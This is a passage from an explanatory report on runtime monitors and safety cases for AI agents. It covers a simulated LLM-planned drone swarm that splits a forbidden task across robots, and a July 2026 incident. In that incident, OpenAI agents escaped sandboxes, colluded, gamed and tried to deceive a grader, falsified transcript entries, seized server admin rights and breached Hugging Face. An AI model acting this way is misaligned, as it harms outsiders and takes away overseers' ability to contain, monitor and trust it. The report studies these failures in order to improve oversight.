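| Robot B waits until robot A has left the aisle | Yes, if B enters early | Yes, once A has left |
| Every request eventually receives an acknowledgement | No | No |

For other properties, whether the monitor can reach a verdict depends on early events. Consider the property, adapted from Amjad and colleagues, that either the second message is a shutdown notice or status messages never stop for good. If the second message is a shutdown notice, the property is true. Otherwise, no later event can settle the question, so the monitor can only report "unknown" from then on.

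Developers can check for this problem before release. Bollig proves that, given a finite model of the system, an algorithm can determine whether a verdict remains possible whatever the monitor has observed so far. If not, the engineers can change the property, most simply by adding a deadline. However, a deadline makes the monitor sensitive to lost data. If an agent acknowledges a request in time but the monitor does not receive the acknowledgement, the monitor reports a violation that did not happen.

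### Three levels of monitors for a robot swarm

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) simulate an intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) mission that combines these difficulties. The mission uses three drones and a ground vehicle. On each robot, a language model plans the tasks and conventional software controls the movement.

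Three rules apply to the group. The robots need authorisation to collect a complete set of four kinds of information about a protected site, even if each robot collects only one kind. Their combined radio emissions must stay within a limit, and no robot may enter a restricted zone without prior authorisation from another member of the group. In the test scenario, the language models divide a prohibited task so that each robot complies with its own rules while the group breaks all three joint rules.

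Kekatos and colleagues use monitors at three levels:

- A platform monitor on each robot checks that robot's own rules, such as which sensors it may use and how much it may transmit.
- A squad monitor combines data from several nearby robots, for example to count how many are in the same zone.
- A mission monitor combines data from the whole group and checks the joint rules.

One of their examples shows why the platform monitors are not enough. Each of four robots may transmit up to 500 bytes, and the group may transmit up to 900. Each robot transmits 300 bytes, so each complies with its own limit, but together they transmit 1,200. Robot 1 records that it transmitted 300 bytes. Its record would be the same if the other three had transmitted 200 bytes each, for a permitted total of 900. By Ferrando's condition, no monitor with only this record can check the group limit.

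Suppose the report from robot 4 does not arrive. The other three reports add up to exactly 900 bytes, which is within the limit. If the mission monitor adds up only the reports it has, it wrongly returns "not violated". The correct verdict is "unknown", because the missing report could bring the total above 900 bytes.

Each verdict from the mission monitor therefore includes a result ("violation", "no violation" or "unknown") and a rating of how complete the evidence is ("sound", "degraded", "incomplete" or "unavailable"). A joint rule gets the rating of its least complete contribution. If the result would be "no violation" but the evidence is not rated "sound", the monitor changes the result to "unknown".

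A "violation" verdict can be valid even when some evidence is missing. If three reports already exceed the limit at 950 bytes, the fourth can only raise the total. The verdict also shows the operator which robots and events caused the violation.

To assign the mark, the system has to detect missing evidence. Reports are numbered, so if reports 1, 2 and 4 arrive, the monitor can detect that report 3 is missing. Numbering does not help if a robot stops reporting, because no later report arrives to reveal the gap. A clock in the mission computer therefore ticks once a second, even when no reports arrive, and the monitor flags any robot that has been silent for too long. The squad computer also stores each report before forwarding it, so it can resend the report after a failure.

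The rule for changing verdicts is stricter than necessary. Suppose the three available reports add up to 350 bytes and robot 4 cannot transmit more than 500. The total is then at most 850 bytes, which is within the group's limit, but the rule still gives "unknown". A developer could refine the rule to use such bounds, but something on robot 4 would then have to enforce its 500-byte limit, because the mission monitor cannot confirm that the robot complied without its report.

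### Results with lost reports and silent robots

Kekatos and colleagues tested the three joint rules by running the mission without faults, with one relevant report removed, and with one robot silenced. They also tested a central monitor that receives the same reports but does not track whether any are missing.

| Monitoring | No fault | One report missing | One robot silent | False all-clears in total |
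|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform monitors only | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found | 9 |
| Central monitor without completeness marks | 3 of 3 found | 2 of 3 found | 1 of 3 found | 3 |
| Mission monitor with completeness marks | 3 of 3 found | 2 found, 1 unknown | 1 found, 2 unknown | 0 |

The platform monitors have nine false all-clears because the researchers counted an all-clear for the mission whenever every platform monitor reported compliance.

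The completeness marks did not help the monitor find more violations. With a fault present, the monitor with completeness marks and the central monitor both found three of the six violations. For the other three, the central monitor reported that nothing was wrong, while the monitor with completeness marks reported "unknown". The silent robot's missing report concerned camera images, and without them the set of collected information looked incomplete. Part of the data on radio emissions was also missing because of that robot's silence.

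The researchers used the fault-free run to define the correct answers, so its perfect result is weaker evidence than it appears. A test with 500 randomly varied missions is more informative, and in it the mission monitor found every violation that the researchers had planted. When they removed one relevant report at random, the central monitor gave a false all-clear in every mission, while the monitor with completeness marks never did.

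Both ways of detecting missing evidence were necessary. Without the check for missing numbers, the monitor gave one false all-clear when a report was missing, and without the clock it gave two when a robot stopped reporting.

The marks must also pass from one level to the next. In a test with two squads, the robots in one squad collected three of the four kinds of information and a robot in the other collected the fourth. Neither squad had all four, so only the mission monitor could detect the violation. When one report went missing inside the first squad, the squad monitor marked its summary "incomplete" and the mission monitor returned "unknown", whereas a mission monitor that ignored the mark wrongly reported no violation.

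Kekatos and colleagues report the share of violations for which a monitor does not give a false all-clear. Across four kinds of mission, the share is 100 per cent with completeness marks, 50 per cent for the central monitor and zero for the platform monitors. But a monitor that always reported "unknown" would also score 100 per cent, so a safety case also needs to show how often the monitor reports "unknown" when nothing is wrong.

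The answer depends partly on how long a robot may be silent before the monitor flags it. The researchers varied this limit in 300 simulated missions with irregular radio contact.

| Permitted silence | False warnings per mission | Time to detect a silenced robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | About 2.9 | Not given |
| 5 seconds | About 0.5 | About 4 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 0 | About 9 seconds |

Processing is fast compared with these times. The mission monitor took 1.2 milliseconds to evaluate data from 1,000 robots. On a working message system, reports typically took 3.7 milliseconds to pass through the network and the monitor, or 42 milliseconds when the link dropped a tenth of the messages and had to repeat them. A faster computer would therefore hardly shorten the time to detect a silent robot.

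### What the swarm monitors take on trust

The results come from simulations in which the researchers knew the correct answers. They connected the monitors to widely used robot software and simulated the drones' flight, but did not use physical robots. They describe the study as a controlled test of the design and caution against reading the figures of 0 and 100 per cent as detection rates in real operation.

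The monitors also rely on truthful reports. Kekatos and colleagues assume that misleading a language model can change a robot's plans but not the record of its actions. In an additional test, they had the robots understate their emissions, so that the reports added up to 800 bytes when the true total was 1,200. Every report arrived, so a monitor that relied on them alone found no violation. A separate radio receiver measured the true total and exposed the discrepancy. The completeness mark therefore indicates only whether the expected reports arrived. To check whether they are true, the developer needs a second source of data, as with the mapping rovers' position errors.

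A report can also disappear too early for the system to detect the loss. In the design that Kekatos and colleagues describe, the squad computer numbers the reports, so a report that never reaches it leaves no gap in the numbering. If the robot keeps sending other reports, the clock does not flag the loss either. The robot's radio software is supposed to repeat each report until the squad computer confirms receipt, so the safety case depends on that software too.

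The mission monitor can detect only violations of written rules. If the robots combine permitted actions into a harmful result that no rule describes, every monitor reports "no violation" with sound evidence. The same can happen if the harm builds up over several missions and the monitor counts only one mission at a time.

Nobody has fully proved that the two-part verdicts are correct. Kekatos and colleagues adapt an argument from their earlier work on networks of connected devices and leave a full proof to future work. The argument covers rules for which a finite set of events proves a violation and no further event can cancel it. They classify all three joint rules as rules of this kind.

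The rule on radio emissions belongs there because additional reports never lower the total. But the other two rules are violated only if nobody gave authorisation. If the command centre authorises a robot to enter the restricted zone and this message goes missing, the monitor has a record of the entry but not of the authorisation, so the rule as written gives "violation". For these two rules, a "violation" verdict also needs complete evidence, at least about authorisations. A false alarm is usually less dangerous than a false all-clear, but it can still cause harm if the system reacts automatically, for example by recalling a robot from an urgent task.

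### "Unknown" in the safety case

In a safety case, an "unknown" verdict neither supports nor refutes the claim that the group stays within its limit. In the terms of the Adelard templates, it is an undercutting defeater, whereas a correct "violated" verdict is a rebutting one. The developer therefore has to show what the system does until the claim has support again.

Research on monitoring gives only a partial answer. Bonakdarpour and colleagues' overview said that nobody had studied how the verdicts of distributed monitors should feed back into the system. Ferrando's more recent software lets developers choose whether to allow an action (fail-open) or block it (fail-closed) when the monitor that must approve it gives no usable verdict. If events go missing on the way to a monitor, the software marks the monitor as out of sync instead of letting it continue with old data.

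Fail-closed is the natural choice for a safeguard, but it works only if the software can block an action before it takes effect. It may also block safe actions. Blocking must itself be safe, and blocking some commands to a spacecraft's thrusters is not.

If robot 4 loses contact, it may not receive orders from the mission computer. The computer can tell the other three robots to stop transmitting, but robot 4 may continue. It therefore needs its own rule, such as to stop transmitting after 5 seconds without contact. If it can transmit at most 20 bytes per second, it sends no more than 100 bytes in that time.

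The engineers can then keep a reserve for transmissions that the mission monitor has not recorded. If at most one robot loses contact at a time, they need a reserve of 100 bytes and can order all robots to stop when the recorded total reaches 800. If radio interference can cut off all four at once, they need 400 bytes and must give the order at 500. This calculation leaves out the short time reports and orders take to arrive.

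Another option is to change the rule so that local monitors can check it. If each robot may transmit only 225 bytes, the group cannot exceed 900 even when no reports arrive, but a robot that needs 300 bytes cannot use what the others have left over. The equivalent for the four kinds of information would be to forbid all robots from collecting one particular kind, which would also rule out permitted missions.

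The appropriate response depends on the reason for the verdict, so the safety case should distinguish between the causes of an "unknown".

| Cause of the "unknown" | When it can end | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline has not yet passed | At the deadline | Continue |
| A report is missing | When the report arrives | Hold back actions that depend on it and request the report again |
| An agent is silent | When contact returns | Use the reserve and the agent's own rule for lost contact |
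| The monitor never receives the necessary data | Only after a change to the system | Add a data source or narrow the claim before release |
| No finite record can settle the property | Never | Add a deadline before release |

The developer should also state how often "unknown" may occur and how long it may last. In the swarm simulation, flagging robots after 2 seconds of silence produced almost three false warnings per mission. Stopping the robots at each warning might make the mission impractical, and staff who had to respond to each one might start to ignore them.

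After a mission, the operator should try to resolve the remaining "unknown" verdicts. In one of the tests by Kekatos and colleagues, an "unknown" changed to "violation" when the missing robot's data arrived. By then, the central monitor had already given a false all-clear, and a commander could have acted on it.

Leaving out unresolved verdicts can also make the violation rate look too low. Suppose 1,000 missions produce 950 verdicts of "not violated" and 50 of "unknown". If the developer leaves out the 50, the other 950 support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the violation rate is below about 0.3 per cent. But if all 50 missions contained a violation, the rate across the 1,000 missions was 5 per cent. The developer cannot assume that the 50 resemble the rest, because whatever interrupted the reports, such as radio interference or an attack, may also have made a violation more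 likely.

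## OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident and the safety cases proposed afterwards

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI formed a group, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Kekatos and colleagues, by contrast, designed their robots to work as a group and monitored the group as a whole.

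Each agent was a language model that could write and run programs. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had its own sandbox, a computing environment intended to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities.

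OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, each published an account of the incident on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reconstructs the events and sets out the company's remedies. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. A researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also worked on METR's investigation.

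### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the evaluation. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started the message exchange that the others came to use most. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages, and by 13 July the total exceeded 70,000 messages and files.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet and begin exchanging messages |
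| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation there |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack, attributed it to an autonomous AI agent, and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. The alert of 19 July came eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet and six days after the attack ended.

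### What OpenAI recorded and what it watched

OpenAI recorded far more of the agents' activity than anyone watched. The stored transcripts contain each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI already had monitors for this reasoning but used them mainly on its employees' use of coding agents, rather than on research workloads like this evaluation. The alerts that reached staff came from tools that track network traffic, account activity and server failures.

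These tools gave warnings before the attack. On 27 June, one of them flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an earlier ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a shared server to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July, the server failed under the agents' activity. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline and set up a rebuilt version. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

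By about 26 May, an internal team had observed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and it is still reviewing how it handles such signals.

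On 27 June, the monitor worked and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing. Their finding contradicted the assumption that the agents were isolated from one another, but nobody acted on the contradiction. When staff repaired the server in early July, the OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise the significance of the messages. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy tie each monitor to a claim so that a contradicted assumption does not go unaddressed.

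### The isolation assumption without a monitor

The agents ran in separate sandboxes but installed software from the same package server. METR notes that this server does not isolate its users' activity and that, as far as the investigators understand, its makers did not design it to prevent communication between users. Anyone who argued that separate sandboxes kept the agents from communicating therefore also assumed that the agents would use the server only to install software.

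None of the alerts OpenAI describes came from a monitor for that assumption. The monitors observed the server but did not check whether the assumption held. They could detect a server failure or unusual account behavior, but an exchange of messages that caused neither raised no alarm.

The repair in July had a similar weakness. OpenAI removed the login that the agents had shared and blocked the routes they had misused. This was evidence only that those routes were closed, and within three days the agents were communicating through another route. A monitor that directly checked whether any agent received information from another would not have depended on engineers predicting the route.

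The evaluation also assumed that its tasks could be solved. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI suspects that some of these are impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A count of tasks that no attempt had solved could have been a warning, although an unsolved task may simply be hard.

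### What the later investigations found

After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of stored transcripts from training and evaluation. It found that cheating had increased during the training of the model mainly responsible for the attack. This was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents had also increasingly probed the computers they were running on.

The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant over one of the training runs, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A safety performance indicator that counted all such messages would not have shown the increase in serious cases. The model was also trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, so the gap in monitoring may have shaped its behaviour.

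Three of the independent investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and a small part of the relevant activity was missing from their data.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. METR found that about 7 per cent of those it evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different records, but a developer who offers transcripts as evidence has to establish which records were affected, because a monitor that reads a false entry can wrongly report that nothing is amiss.

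The two accounts also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not remove the agents' motive to investigate the scorer.

METR did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's remedies, and it did not receive OpenAI's report before publication. This investigation therefore does not independently confirm OpenAI's figures on those incidents and remedies.

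### The proposal of September 2026

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each increase in capability brings new and complex behaviour.

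The technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them. Alignment here means that a model acts as its developers intend. Written as claims in a safety case, with one possible defeater each, the guidelines look like this:

| Claim | Evidence that the guidelines call for | Possible defeater |
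|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward misaligned behaviour | Agents and people review the training data, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the environment | Reviewers overlook a new way of cheating |
| The model cannot leave its training environment | Versions of the model saved during training attack the environment and every service it can reach | A later version is more capable |
| Monitors detect misaligned actions in time | A live monitor that misses few cases, alerts to on-call staff and automatic pauses | The model's reasoning does not mention its plan |

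The claim about training addresses a fault OpenAI found in its own runs. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent obtained the original and copied it, and the grader gave it a high score, so training strengthened the behaviour. A model that recognises it is being tested might also behave well only in tests, so under the guidelines developers should track this recognition and set thresholds at which they block further progress.

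Under the guidelines, developers should test containment by having their own models attack it repeatedly. A successful attack disproves the claim that the model is contained, but a failed one shows only that this version did not find a way out that time. Developers also have to decide how long a failed attack counts as evidence while training makes the model more capable.

OpenAI had evidence that this claim could fail. On 20 September, eight days before the proposal, a model in training got past the strengthened network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

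The guidelines also recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them later, such as in write-once storage. This preserves them for an investigation, but it does not correct entries that were already false when stored.

OpenAI also proposes that several senior managers review each safety case and that any of them be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo the model's effects.

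OpenAI's guidelines have a counterpart for each claim in the Adelard monitor template: alignment training for the component's performance, live monitoring for the guards, and an automatic pause for the recovery action. Containment adds another layer. The developer would still have to defend the side claim that the layers together are sufficient and do not fail for the same reason.

The July incident gives reason to doubt that monitoring is independent of the agents being monitored. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems gained access to credentials for the security monitoring tool. OpenAI's August report recommends several overlapping and independent controls, and assumes that models may also attack the controls.

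### How quickly monitoring has to work

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the monitoring OpenAI described on 29 October has four layers. Small classifiers called activation probes check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. An AI reviewer then examines recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent studies the longer record and can run code to check the evidence. Serious cases go to human responders. For frontier training runs and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, monitoring starts with the reviewer instead of the probes.

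OpenAI accepts false alarms from the probes so that they miss few problems. It also sends a random 5 per cent of unflagged activity for further review. This helps with the problem of the mapping rovers, whose monitors could not count the errors they missed. If the probes miss 1,000 problems, about 50 will be in the sample, and multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of the total. The sample is much less informative about rare problems. If the probes miss 10 serious cases in a year, there is about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) that the sample contains none of them. The estimate also omits any problem that the AI reviewer fails to recognise.

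The system must then act before harm occurs. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes in frontier training runs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it also aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If each step takes the full 30 minutes, an hour and a half passes before anyone pauses the run.

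Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents in July developed a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. A monitoring delay of an hour and a half would have been short enough to interrupt that work, but some harmful actions take minutes, and for those the safety case would have to rely on containment.

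Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports evidence from OpenAI that the system is fast enough. OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the September incident, the live system flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

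The two cases are not a fair sample, because OpenAI knew about the July incident when it expanded the monitors, and an escape that the live system missed would not be on the list. Even in a fair sample, two detections in two cases would show only that the catch rate is at least about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The choice of starting point also matters. Agents had reached the public internet more than 76 hours before the first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's systems, so the replayed alert seems to have followed a later step.

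On 27 June, staff understood the alert and let the run continue, so speed would not have been enough then either. Under the new rule, staff can let a run continue after one of the most serious alerts only if the alert is false. The 27 June alert was true, so the rule would have required them to stop the run if the alert had been classed as that serious. In August, OpenAI was still developing the severity levels, which are to include unauthorised coordination between agents.

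### Reasoning as evidence

OpenAI aims to monitor the reasoning of all workloads in which a model is connected to tools. In August, its monitoring requirement covered training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. For Astra, Sol's more capable successor, the requirement covered all tool use. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November monitoring covered most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

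According to the same post, OpenAI relies more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it cannot yet rely on a model's alignment. The post also concludes from the July incident that sandboxes alone are not enough for highly capable models. If a misaligned model escapes its sandbox, monitoring is the remaining safeguard.

Whether runtime monitoring can support a safety case depends on monitorability, which OpenAI defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this out.

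OpenAI found that the models in July were very explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the graders, and METR found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. A monitor that could read one agent's reasoning could therefore have detected the group's activity, which a local monitor that sees only actions can miss.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found models harder to monitor as their capabilities grow. OpenAI therefore proposes that the criteria for allowing models past the first of several capability limits should focus on how well they can be monitored.

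Under the formula for monitors with partial coverage, a monitor misses more misaligned actions if fewer of them leave a sign in the reasoning or the actions. If 95 per cent leave a sign and the monitor recognises 99 per cent of these, it misses about 6 per cent of all misaligned actions. If only 80 per cent leave a sign, the same monitor misses about 21 per cent. Improving it to recognise 99.9 per cent of the signs would reduce this only to about 20 per cent.

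The operator might not notice the decline in monitorability, because a less monitorable model causes fewer alerts, as does a better aligned one. To distinguish the two, the developer needs to test the monitor on cases where the model is known to have misbehaved and count how many it detects. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and is developing better ways to measure it.

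Training can worsen the problem by making a model's reasoning less revealing. If a grader lowers a model's score whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The September guidelines therefore keep the reasoning hidden from automated graders. Developers may also gradually select for models whose reasoning reveals less if they repeatedly discard models that trigger the reasoning monitor. A safety case that uses the monitor as evidence should therefore state how the monitor's alerts have influenced training.

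### Safety cases attached to running jobs

In November, OpenAI connected its safety cases to the software that runs its models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the system, Control Room, which gives every research job an identification number. Each job that uses agents must also be linked to an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor or responder stops the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds.

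Control Room fails closed, meaning the software refuses all requests if Control Room is unavailable. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs. This software has fewer versions, so engineers have less to verify. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI wants to eliminate it.

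Blocking output does not undo what an agent has already done, though it is a safer response here than cutting a spacecraft's thrust. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain control of the server. In the first hours of 20 July, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The claim that a stopped job can do no further harm therefore needs evidence about programs, accounts and files that outlast the job.

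The link to a safety case is also of limited use, because Control Room can confirm that managers have approved the document but not that its assumptions still hold. In July, such a document might have stated that the agents were isolated, and the job would have continued unless someone connected the alert of 27 June to that statement. OpenAI has since begun to test this assumption directly by having teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes and communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from.

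### Where the argument should stop

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system. OpenAI's September guidelines apply the argument at an earlier stage, covering only reinforcement learning and not internal use or public release.

The July incident shows why the earlier stage needs its own argument. When OpenAI tested models in the evaluation with the instructions and supporting software of its products, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. A product safety case citing that result could have been correct, but it would not have applied to the same models in an evaluation without those safeguards.

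Habli and other researchers at the University of York had already argued in 2025 for drawing the boundary widely. Their BIG argument is a structure for AI safety cases that are balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts of the argument. A grounded case builds on established safety practice, including considering context and matching effort to the risk.

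This approach looks at the whole system around a model. For the ExploitGym evaluation, the safety case would include the package server, the on-call staff and Hugging Face, which was harmed by a test it had not agreed to and could not stop. Under OpenAI's guidelines, which cover part of this system, developers should attack every service a model could touch during training and define who responds to an alert. But a technical claim that the model stays in its sandbox does not establish whether the benefit of the test justifies the risk to outsiders.

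### Objections and replies

Some critics accept the proposal but doubt that it is sufficient. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi is unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thinks they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI implemented them fully. OpenAI can point out that it has already paused training and that it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found more deception and a tendency to exceed the user's instructions.

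On 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argued in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at scale did not exist. Recording every step is expensive, and the records are often spread over several companies. Human reviewers can also receive more alerts than they can handle, a problem that OpenAI's automated investigators are meant to address. OpenAI's estimate of 20 per cent more computing for monitoring suggests that a large developer can afford it, but a bank that uses agents from several suppliers would still have to combine their records.

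Another objection is that the developer controls the evidence. METR could describe its findings only after OpenAI had a chance to remove non-public information. However, the two agreed on how to describe removals, and METR reports no undisclosed removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges considering how its report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators. OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice and gave them broader data when they pointed out gaps.

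METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder. Investigators would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible and examine whether the planned remedies address the causes. The investigations could take weeks or months. In a safety case, they would serve as a check on the developer's own account of why a monitor or sandbox failed.

The managers who can veto a training run work for the company that wants to complete it. The proposed performance reviews would give them a reason to take safety seriously but would not make them independent. OpenAI replies that its internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. It has published several accounts of its new process but apparently no complete safety case that outsiders could check for missing assumptions.

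Under OpenAI's latest proposal, other companies would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross a capability limit. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts how a text continues. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own values, which come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments might play.
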